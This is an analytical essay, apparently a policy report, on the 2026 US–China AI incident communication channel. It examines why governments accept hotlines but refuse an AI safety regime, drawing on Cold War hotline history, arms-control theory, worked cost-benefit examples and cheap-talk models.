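These lists could already help with some AI incidents. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign hospital's computers has also caused a cyber incident, so countries outside the US–China channel, such as Australia, could use the UN directory to ask about the break-in without waiting for an AI hotline.

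### When the other side has something to deny

The 2016 exchange suggests that a crisis line works better for accidents and crimes by third parties than for deliberate state operations, because the state responsible would have to admit its role to answer honestly.

The best support for the part about crime comes from a channel outside the hotlines. At a summit in June 2021, President Biden pressed Putin to act against ransomware gangs, which lock up victims' data and demand payment. The two governments then began expert talks. On 14 January 2022 the FSB announced that it had arrested members of REvil, one of the best-known gangs, at the request of the United States. Moscow could do this without admitting any fault, and it may have wanted some goodwill while its troops were gathering around Ukraine. Russia invaded less than six weeks later and the cooperation collapsed, so dealing with an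 easy subject did not protect the channel from a serious quarrel.

A government can also blame criminals for its own hacking. In 2015 the American government disclosed that hackers had stolen the records of more than 21 million people from its personnel agency, the Office of Personnel Management. American officials suspected the Chinese state. After the first ministerial meeting that December, Xinhua reported that investigators had found an ordinary criminal case. This may have been true, but if the Americans were right, Beijing had used a dialogue about crime to pass off a state operation as the work of criminals. A government that receives such an answer learns very little, even if the other side reports arrests.

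States do not always deny their operations, either. According to CNAS (2025), Chinese diplomats have reportedly acknowledged that Beijing is infiltrating critical American infrastructure to gain leverage over US support for Taiwan. Admitting this makes sense if the purpose is to intimidate, since a threat works only if the other side knows about it. A better rule is that a government will admit an operation when doing so serves its purpose. A crisis line can carry such an admission, but the message will not reduce tensions.

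The claim that cyber hotlines can clear up accidents is plausible but almost untested. No public case shows one doing so, but this is only weak evidence against the claim, because two governments that quietly settled a misunderstanding would have little reason to announce it.

NotPetya illustrates how a cyber incident can be both an attack and an accident. If the American and British account is correct, the Russian military meant to hit Ukraine, but the program also did enormous damage in countries it was probably not aimed at. An early warning from Moscow could have helped those countries, and Moscow could truthfully have said that it did not intend to harm them. But it could not have sent the warning without admitting the attack on Ukraine.

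A similar problem could arise with AI. Both governments could be fairly honest about the subjects Bessent named before the September 2026 summit, which were uncontrolled agents and attacks by non-state groups. Honesty would be much harder if an uncontrolled agent belonged to an intelligence service and had been spying when it shut down a hospital. The hospital's government would urgently need to know that the damage was an accident, but the only people who could say so would have a secret operation to protect.

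## Why accept a hotline and refuse a safety regime?

Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, even though each expects the other to lie about secret operations. In the same month, both rebuffed calls to slow AI development. The two decisions are consistent, because a distrustful government risks very little by accepting a hotline but could lose a great deal by accepting a safety regime.

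### What each government turned down

The United States opposed an international safety regime before the channel existed. In February 2025 it declined to sign the closing declaration of an international AI summit in Paris. On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that Washington "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that he wanted to use AI to help verify the ban on biological weapons. He evidently had no objection to verification in general, but his proposal did not provide for verifying AI itself.

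In 2026 the argument turned to how fast AI should advance. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to advance their models more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they agreed. Two days later Trump said that AI development "will not be stopped" and that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to an Axios report excerpted in *Trump Says He Is the Only Guardrail Needed for AI* (Corky, 2026), a post on the forum Drudge Retort. Financial Express reports in *'China has no guardrails'* that he telephoned a technology conference that month and called the idea of AI taking over the world "a hoax". VOA reports that he has also made clear he does not want the United States to share its technological lead with China.

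Trump sounded milder in November. CBS interviewed him on 6 November, three days after his party lost both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). Asked whether the country should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China, he said the risks were manageable. He said "I don't mind guardrails", but he did not want regulations that would put America in "a deep second position", according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*.

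Trump was talking about working with the Democrats, so he presumably meant American law. He also uses the word "guardrail" loosely. In a Fox News interview published on 11 September, he had said that the United States already had guardrails, citing the government's decision to bar Anthropic from its contracts. Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist* notes that a federal judge had ruled that decision illegal the month before. Trump could welcome guardrails like these and still refuse any limit that Beijing would help to write or inspect.

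In the CBS interview Trump also said that "China has no guardrails". This is wrong as a description of Chinese law, which has required security assessments for many public AI services since 2023, although much of the assessment concerns political content. But if Trump believes that China recognises no restraints, he will expect it to cheat on a safety regime.

On 14 September, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei by saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He offered no support for slowing down, though he did not explicitly say that China would refuse. Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* records that the question put to him also mentioned Amodei's claim that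 Chinese AI threatens American national security.

NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* points out that Amodei also wants the United States to keep its lead and to tighten controls on exports of advanced AI technology to China. The state-backed *Global Times* called his proposal a "Cold War playbook". Beijing was therefore rejecting a slowdown that came with a plan to keep China behind, so its rejection is weak evidence of how it would respond to an offer that treated the two countries alike.

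China has objected to a limit on similar grounds before. When the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict nuclear tests in 1963, China, which had not yet tested a bomb, denounced the treaty as a fraud to preserve their monopoly. A government that is behind in a technology has good reason to distrust an agreement that would keep it behind.

China does support international governance of AI in other forms. On 5 June 2026 another spokeswoman, Mao Ning, listed China's Global AI Governance Initiative, its yearly World AI Conference and its plan for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026) quotes her as saying these efforts aim at an "open, equal-footed, just, and non-discriminatory environment for AI development". China could achieve all of that without stopping any of its own AI work. An inspected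 pause in AI development would face both Washington's objection to giving international bodies authority and Beijing's objection to slowing down, at least on American terms.

### What a government gives up by signing

A government that joins a hotline can keep building whatever it likes without admitting inspectors. It can also choose not to send a message or answer a call, since the September texts don't require anyone to use the channel. If the other side lies or keeps quiet, the government is about as well off as it would have been without a hotline.

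A development pause would require each side to stop work that it values and let foreigners check that it had stopped. Neither side could ignore the agreement when it became inconvenient without breaking it. If one side cheated, it might gain a lead that the other could never close.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom described this difference as one of depth in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). The depth of an agreement is how far states have to depart from what they would have done without it. They argued that governments keep most of their treaties because most are shallow and therefore easy to keep. Some scholars had instead taken the high rate of compliance as evidence that international agreements work well without much enforcement. In a deep agreement, each side has more to gain by cheating while the other complies, so a stronger threat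 of punishment is needed. Governments that cannot arrange one settle for a shallower agreement.

By this measure, the September channel is about as shallow as an agreement can be. Washington and Beijing could comply fully by installing a line and never using it, so compliance would be poor evidence of cooperation. It is easy to make a promise that can be ignored without consequence, which also helps to explain why Beijing agreed to several lines with Washington and then left calls unanswered. A duty to report serious incidents within hours would be deeper, because a government would sometimes have to reveal failures that it would rather hide.

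*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) describes a different cost, a state's loss of authority over its own decisions, which it calls a sovereignty cost. This can range from accepting an unwelcome outcome on a single issue to handing an outside body control of a whole area of policy. Sovereignty costs tend to be highest where national security is involved. They rise as an agreement becomes more binding and more precise, and most of all when the parties delegate power to someone else to interpret or enforce the rules.

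Kratsios was complaining about delegation when he spoke of "centralized control". The channel requires no delegation, because each government decides for itself what counts as an incident and whether to say anything. China gives up very little sovereignty by joining a UN forum where diplomats discuss AI, compared with accepting an inspectorate that has the right to enter Chinese data centres, so its enthusiasm for the United Nations does not prove that it would accept more delegation than Washington.

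### A worked example

A simple rule brings these costs together. A state accepts an agreement if

benefit > compliance cost + (chance of undetected cheating × loss)

where the loss is the damage the state would suffer if the other side cheated and got away with it. The following numbers are imaginary, and only their relative sizes matter.

Suppose a hotline is worth 2 to a government and costs 0.2 to run. There is an even chance that the other side will misuse it without being caught, perhaps by sending a false reassurance, doing 0.5 of damage. The expected loss is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45, far below 2, so the government accepts. Even if the other side were certain to cheat, the loss would be only 0.7, so the government can join without asking for inspections.

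The loss of 0.5 is the least certain of these numbers. A government that believed a false reassurance in the middle of an attack could lose much more. The loss stays small only if the government treats every message with suspicion, which also makes true messages less useful.

Now suppose that a pause in developing the most advanced AI is worth 10, five times as much as the hotline. Complying means giving up commercial and military progress, a loss of 4. The chance of undetected cheating is again 0.5, but a rival that secretly continued could gain a decisive lead, so the loss from cheating is 20. The expected loss is 4 + 0.5 × 20 = 14, which is more than 10, so the government refuses the pause, even though a pause that both sides kept would benefit it far more than a hotline.

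If inspection cuts the chance of undetected cheating to 0.1, the cost falls to 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 6, which leaves a margin of 4. The government will then accept the pause only if inspection itself costs it less than 4.

Both governments have to reach that answer, and their estimates will differ. The country in front gives up more by stopping, or at least thinks it does, while the country behind would be agreeing to stay behind. The rule also leaves out Washington's option of trying to slow Chinese AI by restricting chip exports, which doesn't require Washington to stop its own work or rely on a Chinese promise. As long as Washington thinks those restrictions work, a mutual pause has to seem better to it than the restrictions, which is harder than seeming better than doing nothing.

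The rule also distinguishes two reasons for refusing. A leader may fear cheating, which better inspection would reduce, or may see little benefit in slowing down. If a president put the benefit of a pause at 3, even free, perfect inspection would not persuade him, because compliance alone costs 4.

Trump's remarks suggest two reasons for refusing a safety regime. He seems to see little benefit in slowing down when he calls the danger a hoax, and to fear losing ground when he worries about coming second. If the first is his real reason, the engineers working on verification are solving a problem that is not yet blocking an agreement. Guo's answer adds suspicion of the proposer's motives, which is closer to a worry about unequal burdens.

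Leaders can quickly change their view of the benefit. Washington and Moscow agreed to the hotline in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had just frightened them, not because the equipment had become much cheaper. In the example, leaders would accept a pause even without inspection if they valued it at 15 instead of 10. A serious enough AI accident might do more to bring about a safety regime than years of negotiation.

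### Why inspection may cost too much

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the main obstacle to arms control is a conflict between two needs. Inspectors must see enough to be sure that a state is keeping its promise, but not so much that what they learn would help their own side attack it. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both needs, and the states keep arming even if both would prefer to stop.

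Coe and Vaynman test this on the armament of the great powers between the world wars, the Cold War rivalry between the superpowers, and Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War. They estimate that these three cases account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. In Iraq, UN inspectors had to search widely to establish that the government had given up its banned weapons, and the government feared that the inspectors would also learn how to attack it. This fear had some basis, as American newspapers reported in early 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspection mission to eavesdrop on the organisations that protected Saddam Hussein.

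A pause in AI development would raise the same difficulty. To confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden model, an inspector would need to know what its chips are doing. But the same machines may hold a company's finished models, which a thief could copy, along with its methods, its customers' data and perhaps military work.

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe identify two features of a technology that make arms control harder, and AI seems to have both. The first is that military and civilian uses look alike, so inspectors have to look closely. The second is that the technology is integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so close inspection also exposes a great deal of other information.

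The table below adds this problem to the worked example. The pause is still worth 10 and complying still subtracts 4, but a more thorough inspection now subtracts more because it reveals more.

| Inspection | Chance of undetected cheating | Expected loss (chance × 20) | Cost of being inspected | Total cost, including 4 for compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 14 |
| Light | 0.3 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
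| Thorough | 0.1 | 2 | 5 | 11 |

The government refuses in all three rows because light inspection misses too much and thorough inspection reveals too much. If engineers could confirm what the chips were doing without exposing anything else, the harm from thorough inspection might fall to 3. That would bring the total to 9, and the government would accept. So if the refusals of 2026 stem from fear of cheating, they need not be permanent.

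### A first step or a substitute?

Even if the two governments will accept only a hotline for now, it may affect their chances of agreeing on more later. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote that an AI hotline could be "a step in the right direction", The Straits Times reports. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for future cooperation.

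George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group argued more generally for starting with easy subjects, because early results can build trust (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). But the easy subject he recommended was farm trade, and he put AI among the difficult ones.

The rule in the worked example suggests how a hotline could lead to a safety regime. Officials who exchange honest reports about incidents may come to think cheating less likely. They may also learn that dangerous failures are more common than they had assumed, which would raise the benefit of preventing them. Abbott and Snidal similarly argue that governments unsure how an issue will develop can use a loose agreement to learn before they commit to more.

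The opposing argument is that a channel takes the place of a safety regime. It lets both presidents show concern about AI while requiring little of them. Voters and company executives who wanted limits may relax, and officials may spend their time on telephone procedures instead of rules. The channel might make the race feel safe enough to continue. A critic could point out that the two presidents announced it less than two weeks after Amodei's call to slow down, but they had already agreed in May to talk about AI.

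Supporters of the first-step view often cite 1963. On 5 August, 46 days after the hotline memorandum, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

Yet talks on a test ban had begun in 1958. On 10 June 1963, ten days before the hotline agreement was signed, Kennedy announced that the three governments would soon meet in Moscow to discuss a ban. The hotline opened 25 days after they signed the test ban treaty, so nobody could have used it to negotiate the treaty. Agreeing on the hotline may have helped by showing each side that the other could complete a negotiation. But the Cuban missile crisis could explain both agreements, even if neither led to the other.

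The treaty also fits Coe and Vaynman's argument rather well. The talks had been stuck for years over underground tests, which are hard to tell from earthquakes at a distance. Washington wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, while Khrushchev, who suspected spying, would accept no more than three. The negotiators reached agreement by leaving out underground tests and banning only the kinds that each side could detect from outside the other's borders.

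People who fear that a hotline would take the place of a safety regime can also cite the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Radioactive fallout had frightened the public, and much of the protest faded once most testing moved underground. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out well over half of all their nuclear tests after they signed. Governments did not adopt a complete ban until 1996, and it has never entered into force. This is decent evidence that a small limit can reduce pressure for a larger one. It is weaker evidence about hotlines, because a hotline doesn't end something that people can see and fear, as the partial ban did.

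Other lines and notification agreements give a slightly better idea of what tends to follow.

| Agreement | Were the two sides already negotiating limits? | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet hotline, June 1963 | Yes, since 1958 | Partial test ban, August 1963 |
| US–Soviet nuclear accidents agreement, September 1971 | Yes, since 1969 | Limits on long-range missiles and missile defences, May 1972 |
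| US–Soviet risk reduction centres, September 1987 | Yes, since 1981, with a break | Treaty eliminating ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, December 1987 |
| US–China line between presidents, April 1998 | No | A pledge in June not to target nuclear missiles at each other, with no way to check it |
| US–Russia cyber links, June 2013 | No | No limits, and Washington suspended the related working group in 2014 |

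Each Cold War agreement came shortly before a real limit on weapons, but governments had already been negotiating limits for years. In the cases without such talks, no real limit followed. Hotlines seem to accompany arms control when governments already want it, and there is little sign that they make governments want it. The Cold War cases are also evidence that a hotline need not crowd out limits. But five cases are too few to be conclusive, and we cannot know whether, without the 1963 hotline, the test ban would have come sooner, later or not at all.

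The 2026 channel looks more like those of 1998 and 2013. Washington and Beijing were not negotiating any limit on AI development when they agreed to the channel. The closest thing to such a limit since then is the unwritten pledge on military AI that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit.

The substitute argument would gain real support if officials began to cite the channel as a reason to delay rules on AI. Trump's remark about guardrails is slight evidence against the argument, because safeguards were still under discussion six weeks after the September agreement. But he had just lost an election and was offering to work with the winners, so the remark may have had little to do with the channel.

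### How much the relationship allows

Chris McGuire doubts that the two countries can manage much more than the September results, citing how close the race is, VOA reports. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. In the worked example, a close race raises the loss from cheating, because a short secret effort might be enough to overtake the other side.

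Kyle Chan, who thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely, told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve talks, according to The Straits Times. Chan and McGuire can both be right, since a president may feel far enough ahead to discuss the risks but not to stop. But if Chan is right, the talks depend partly on Trump's belief that he is winning, and a strong new Chinese model could make them harder for him to defend at home.

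Warmer relations between the two presidents may not change much. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but said it would not alter America's basic choice to compete with China. The same article notes that Bessent's Treasury Department helped draft the latest restrictions on Chinese access to chips. Bessent also leads the American side of the AI dialogue, so if he proposed a limit on safety grounds, Chinese officials would have reason to suspect another attempt to hold China back.

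## How does wording affect what governments will accept?

Fear of falling behind explains most of what Washington and Beijing refused in 2026, but they still had to choose words for the little they accepted. Some of those words determine what an official has to do when an incident happens, while others only make an agreement easier to announce at home. We can tell which are which by replacing a word with its alternative and asking whether anyone would have to act differently.

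### "SI" in Washington, "AI" in Beijing

The most visible difference between the September texts is their name for AI, which has almost no practical effect. On 22 September Trump announced that his administration would call AI "super intelligence" in official communications, according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. He complained that the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House then announced that Trump and Xi had agreed on the new term.

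Beijing's list of results, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), does not mention an agreement on the name and uses "AI" throughout. The foreign ministry said only that China respects the American choice (Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026)). Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the name, and The Straits Times notes that China has neither confirmed nor denied this. If Xi had promised that China would use the name too, Beijing broke that promise in its first publication. More likely, he did not object to Washington using it, and the White House called that an agreement.

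Elsewhere, "superintelligence" (SI) usually means AI that far exceeds human ability in almost everything, so a lawyer could argue that an ordinary fault in a hospital's software is not an "SI incident". That argument is weak. Belta's *США и Китай договорились создать канал связи по инцидентам с ИИ* reports that the White House presented SI as a replacement for the term AI, not as a name for a more advanced kind.

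Unlike Xinhua's English version of the list, its Chinese version leaves out "bilateral" and calls the November meeting the next "dialogue" instead of the next "exchange", but neither change affects anyone's duties. The word it uses for incident, *shijian*, can also mean "event". Chinese has a separate word for an accident, *shigu*, so *shijian* doesn't imply that the harm was either accidental or intended.

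Because the governments published separate texts, each could describe the same promise to its own public. The day after the summit, Trump said that the United States did not want to "integrate" its AI development with China's and wanted to keep its lead, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制*. China's state broadcaster wrote on one of its social media accounts that the two countries needed to fight side by side against the risks.

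On 28 September a foreign reporter suggested to Guo Jiakun that the new mechanism reflected American thinking, because China had favoured a broad approach that included ethical rules, while Washington wanted it to cover only AI safety and warnings between particular parties (Sputnik). Guo repeated China's preference for the United Nations and said China was also willing to talk to the United States, according to UDN's *中美AI對話 陸外交部：應堅持發揮聯合國主渠道作用*. There was no joint statement for him to explain, so he could avoid saying whose idea had prevailed.

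Agreements written in two languages can also hide a real disagreement. In the 1979 communiqué that established diplomatic relations between the United States and China, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese version uses *chengren*, which is closer to "recognises". American officials told the Senate that they considered the English text binding, and the two governments still dispute what Washington accepted. No similar dispute is known to lie behind the use of "SI" and "AI".

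### How "notification" became "communication"

A more important change came before the summit. Lianhe Zaobao reports that when Bessent met He Lifeng on 20 September, they discussed a safety notification mechanism for major AI incidents that rise to the level of national security. Five days later, the White House announced only a "communication channel" for "incidents", without the words "safety", "notification", "major" or "national security".

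Dropping "notification" matters most, because under a notification mechanism one government is supposed to notify the other, whereas a government can provide a communication channel just by keeping a line working. Dropping "major" and "national security" nominally widened the range of events covered, but it added no obligation for either government, since neither has to report any of them.

The American proposal may never have been as strong as it sounded, so the weaker final wording does not necessarily mean that Chinese negotiators struck out the stronger words. UDN's *川習會前美拋AI通報機制*, which relays a report by the American news outlet Politico, cites four people with knowledge of the plan who said it amounted to a direct line between Bessent and He. One of them stressed that it was not a formal body of experts. If they were right, the final wording described the plan more accurately than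 the earlier wording did.

Bessent had not given up on notification, though. In his November speech, he hoped to build a channel with China for reporting risks, according to iFeng's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026). That sounds like an American aim rather than something Beijing had already accepted.

Dropping the word "safety" also made the commitment less demanding. Two governments can discuss an incident afterwards without changing how anyone builds AI, but safety is a property of the systems, so a promise about it raises questions about how companies test their models and who may stop a release. The word is hard to translate too, because the Chinese *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security". A Chinese official could take an "AI safety channel" to include stolen data or political content. CBS News used "AI safety channel" in its headline, although neither government's passage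 on AI contains the word "safety".

An agreement that uses the word "incident" can still be strong. The 1972 US–Soviet agreement on preventing incidents at sea forbids each navy to simulate attacks by aiming its weapons at the other's passing ships. The AI channel is weak because the governments have published no such rules for it.

Both sides also dropped some of their preferred terms between May and September. After Trump's visit to Beijing, Guo said that the two countries should promote the development of AI and improve its "governance" (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Bessent used the term "best practices" and talked about keeping advanced models away from non-state groups, according to World Journal's *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話*. The September texts refer only to "risks and benefits", which lets Beijing discuss access to technology as a benefit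 and Washington discuss criminals and terrorists as risks.

### Four descriptions of the same problem

Officials and experts describe the purpose of AI talks in four main ways, each of which asks a government to accept something different.

| Description | Who has used it | What a government accepts by using it |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing accidents | Bessent, and researchers in both countries | Either side's systems may do harm that nobody intended |
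| Arms control | Some security analysts | AI is partly a weapon, and both sides should limit it and allow checks |
| Slowing development | Amodei, Altman and Musk | The present pace is dangerous, and even the leader should give up some speed |
| Human control | Xi, Biden and Bessent | People should have the final say, though over what is often unclear |

The first description is the easiest for governments to share because it accuses nobody. Tsinghua CISS warns that because major powers deeply mistrust each other, one side could easily misread a cyber incident involving AI as intentional escalation. An American official could give the same warning in the same words.

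At a Brookings event in October, Kyle Chan proposed starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about worrying incidents, before negotiating what each side must disclose (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)). The word "selective" reassures both governments that they may keep secrets, but it makes the proposal easier to accept mainly by reducing what they are asked to share.

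James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, was asked at the same event whether arms control was a suitable framework. "The short answer is no," he said. He pointed out that the two countries see the risks differently and that negotiators lack the data they would need. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

After the Geneva talks of 2024, China-US Focus suggested including AI in discussions of arms control and risk reduction between the Chinese and American security communities, though it expected no formal treaty soon. But in July 2024 Beijing suspended nuclear talks with Washington in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, and it might also have suspended an AI channel labelled as arms control.

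*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that Trump responded to the call to slow down by calling fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China, while Beijing and its state media treated Amodei's warnings as a way to help the United States. They can hardly both be right about who would gain overall, but they were probably reacting to different parts of Amodei's proposal.

Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that Trump had asked American companies to keep going so that they would stay ahead of China. He focused on the slowdown, while Beijing focused on the export controls that came with it. Xi had said in March 2023 that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. To someone who already believes that, a request to slow down from the head of an American AI company looks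 like more of the same. A neutral word such as "pacing" might soften the first reaction, but it would leave the export controls in place.

Human control is easier for both presidents to accept. Before the September summit, Trump said that he wanted to leave the technology as it was and added, "That is China's position also" (Khaleej Times). Xi, however, said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control". Both men could agree to that without slowing anything down, as long as nobody specified which decisions a person must make. The wording began to matter once Bessent applied the phrase to "major" military operations.

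### The seat belt objection

China objects more generally to crisis lines and "guardrails", the usual American word for arrangements that stop competition from turning into conflict. American officials and scholars have reported that Chinese counterparts compare them to seat belts that encourage a driver to speed. The evidence for this comparison is second-hand, mostly from American accounts of private meetings.

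The best public source for the argument is a press conference that Qin Gang, then China's foreign minister, gave on 7 March 2023, a month after the balloon was shot down. He said that if the United States kept speeding down the wrong path, "no amount of guardrails can prevent derailing". He also said that Washington's idea of guardrails really meant that China should not respond when attacked. That June the defence minister, Li Shangfu, told a conference in Singapore that the way to prevent incidents was for foreign ships and aircraft to stay away from Chinese waters and airspace.

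This argument is reasonable on its own terms. American forces patrol close to China far more often than Chinese forces patrol close to the United States. If the risk of a collision is one of the few things that might make Washington cut back its patrols, a hotline that reduces the risk also removes a reason to do so. Beijing would then be helping to keep the patrols it objects to in place permanently.

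The United States replies that the patrols are legal and will continue anyway, so the choice is whether to have a working crisis line when they happen. Lloyd Austin told the same Singapore conference that dialogue "is not a reward".

Experience with the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea supports the American side. The two navies kept following each other closely, but in 1985 US Navy Secretary John Lehman said incidents were far less frequent than before the agreement. If protection had made the crews reckless, incidents should have increased. But the agreement included rules of conduct as well as a way to complain, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of a communication line alone.

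In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested whether real seat belts encourage careless driving. They found that wearing belts reduced deaths, and they found no significant evidence that it made drivers more careless. This result may not apply to governments in a crisis, because drivers are not usually trying to show each other how determined they are.

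The objection is also less persuasive for AI than for patrols. Beijing sees only the United States as acting dangerously in the South China Sea, but Chinese companies are also racing to develop AI, and a Chinese AI agent could one day break into an American power company. Beijing would then have to explain the incident. This may be partly why it accepted an AI channel while still objecting to military guardrails.

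### The red telephone

News reports explained the channel more simply by comparing it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The headline of *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* calls it "nuclear-hotline-style". The comparison makes an important idea familiar, because readers know that Washington and Moscow could talk without trusting each other. Few people think that Kennedy surrendered anything by agreeing to a hotline.

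The comparison is misleading in other ways. It suggests a line between Trump and Xi, but the people who spoke to Politico described one between Bessent and He. It also suggests finished equipment with known procedures. The 1963 memorandum specified the cable route and the teleprinters, but the September 2026 texts contain no such details. Most importantly, the official who answers an AI call may first have to ask a private company what happened, whereas leaders did not have to ask a company about their own missiles.

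The comparison to a red telephone may also be unwelcome in Beijing, which regularly accuses Washington of a "Cold War mentality". It likens China to the Soviet Union and AI to nuclear weapons, which brings back the language of arms control that both governments have avoided. "Communication channel" is a blander term with no Cold War associations.

### Did it help that trade officials led the talks?

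China and the United States already saw their AI dialogue differently in 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that China treated it as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations, rather like earlier talks on climate change, while Washington treated it as a matter of national security and technology governance.

Putting Bessent in charge in 2026 moved the American side closer to the Chinese view. Announcing the first session on 24 September, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry listed "win-win cooperation" among the principles behind the trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). Trade negotiators are used to looking for deals that benefit both sides, while security officials are more likely to start with what the other side might do to them.

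This may have made the talks more comfortable, but there is little evidence that it made them possible. Beijing had agreed to the Geneva talks even though American security officials led them. Chan attaches more importance to a "green light from the top in China", China Daily reports, and Xi had given one in May. The choice of Bessent and He also has a practical effect as well as a presentational one, because it determines who would receive a call if the line does run between them.

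### What experiments show about wording

The best-known experiment on an arms agreement tested whether people's view of a proposal depended on who they thought had made it. Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger describe it in *Barriers to Conflict Resolution* (1991). Researchers asked American pedestrians about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons, attributing the same plan to a different source for each group. When they named President Reagan as the source, 90 per cent thought the plan favoured the United States or treated both sides equally. The figure was 80 per cent for unnamed analysts and 44 per cent for Gorbachev.

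If officials react similarly, texts that don't reveal who proposed what have a practical advantage. The result would also help explain why Amodei's call failed in Beijing, though the export controls gave Chinese officials a reason to object to it no matter who made it.

Officials might be harder to sway than pedestrians, but perhaps not by much. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens and found that political scientists tend to exaggerate the differences between the two groups.

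Wording seems to matter less when people are asked about slowing AI. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023), Jamie Elsey and David Moss surveyed about 2,400 Americans and estimated that 51 per cent would support a pause in some AI research and 25 per cent would oppose it. YouGov polls with several other wordings had found 58 to 61 per cent in favour. Elsey and Moss thought their more neutral question might explain the gap. Supporters still outnumbered opponents by about two to one in their survey, but the questions were about a pause in general, not a deal with China, and were asked three years before the events of 2026.

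None of these studies tested a hotline. The argument that wording helped the 2026 channel rests on the published texts and on what officials and experts told reporters. These sources show which words disappeared between 20 and 25 September, but not whether Beijing would have refused to sign if those words had stayed. The negotiators' drafts might show this, but they are not public.

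## Can a warning help if it cannot be checked?

The most important message sent over an AI crisis channel may be that an incident was an accident. A government that had attacked on purpose could also claim this. Moscow's denials in 2016 had the same weakness. A defence ministry that receives an AI warning may also have to decide how to respond before anyone has finished investigating.

### When talk is cheap

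Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it, whether it is true or false, does not in itself leave the sender worse off. Such a message can still be informative. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Sobel and Crawford (1982) studied a sender who knows more than the receiver, and a receiver whose action affects them both. They found that the sender can pass on some of the truth, but only roughly. Trager (2024) summarizes their result in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, writing that messages can be more precise when the two sides' interests are closer.

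Suppose the harm from an AI incident is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, and only the source government knows the true figure. The victim government wants to respond in proportion, with a response of 80 to harm of 80. The source would like a response 10 points milder. If the victim believed exact figures, the source would report 70 when the harm was 80, so the victim has no reason to believe them.

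The source can still say truthfully whether the harm is above or below 70. The victim then responds with the middle of the range, which is 35 for "below" and 85 for "above". When the harm is exactly 70, the source wants a response of 60, which is 25 away from both. When the harm is lower, the source prefers 35, and when it is higher, the source prefers 85, so it gains nothing by lying. If the source wanted a response 25 or more points milder than the victim did, even this rough message would no longer be credible.

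According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender can reveal everything if both sides want exactly the same thing, but its messages carry no information if one side's gain is always the other's loss. *An experimental study of strategic information transmission* tested the theory in a laboratory and found that messages tended to become less informative as the players' preferences diverged.

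Washington and Beijing have partly shared interests. Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* starts from the puzzle that wars keep happening even though they are costly. That cost gives both governments a reason not to fight over a mistake. If an American AI agent shut down a Chinese hospital by accident, Washington would want Beijing to know it was an accident, and Beijing would want to know that too. Their interests would be closer still if the dangerous system belonged to neither of them. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reports that notices under the September proposal could include warnings of rogue AI anywhere in the world.

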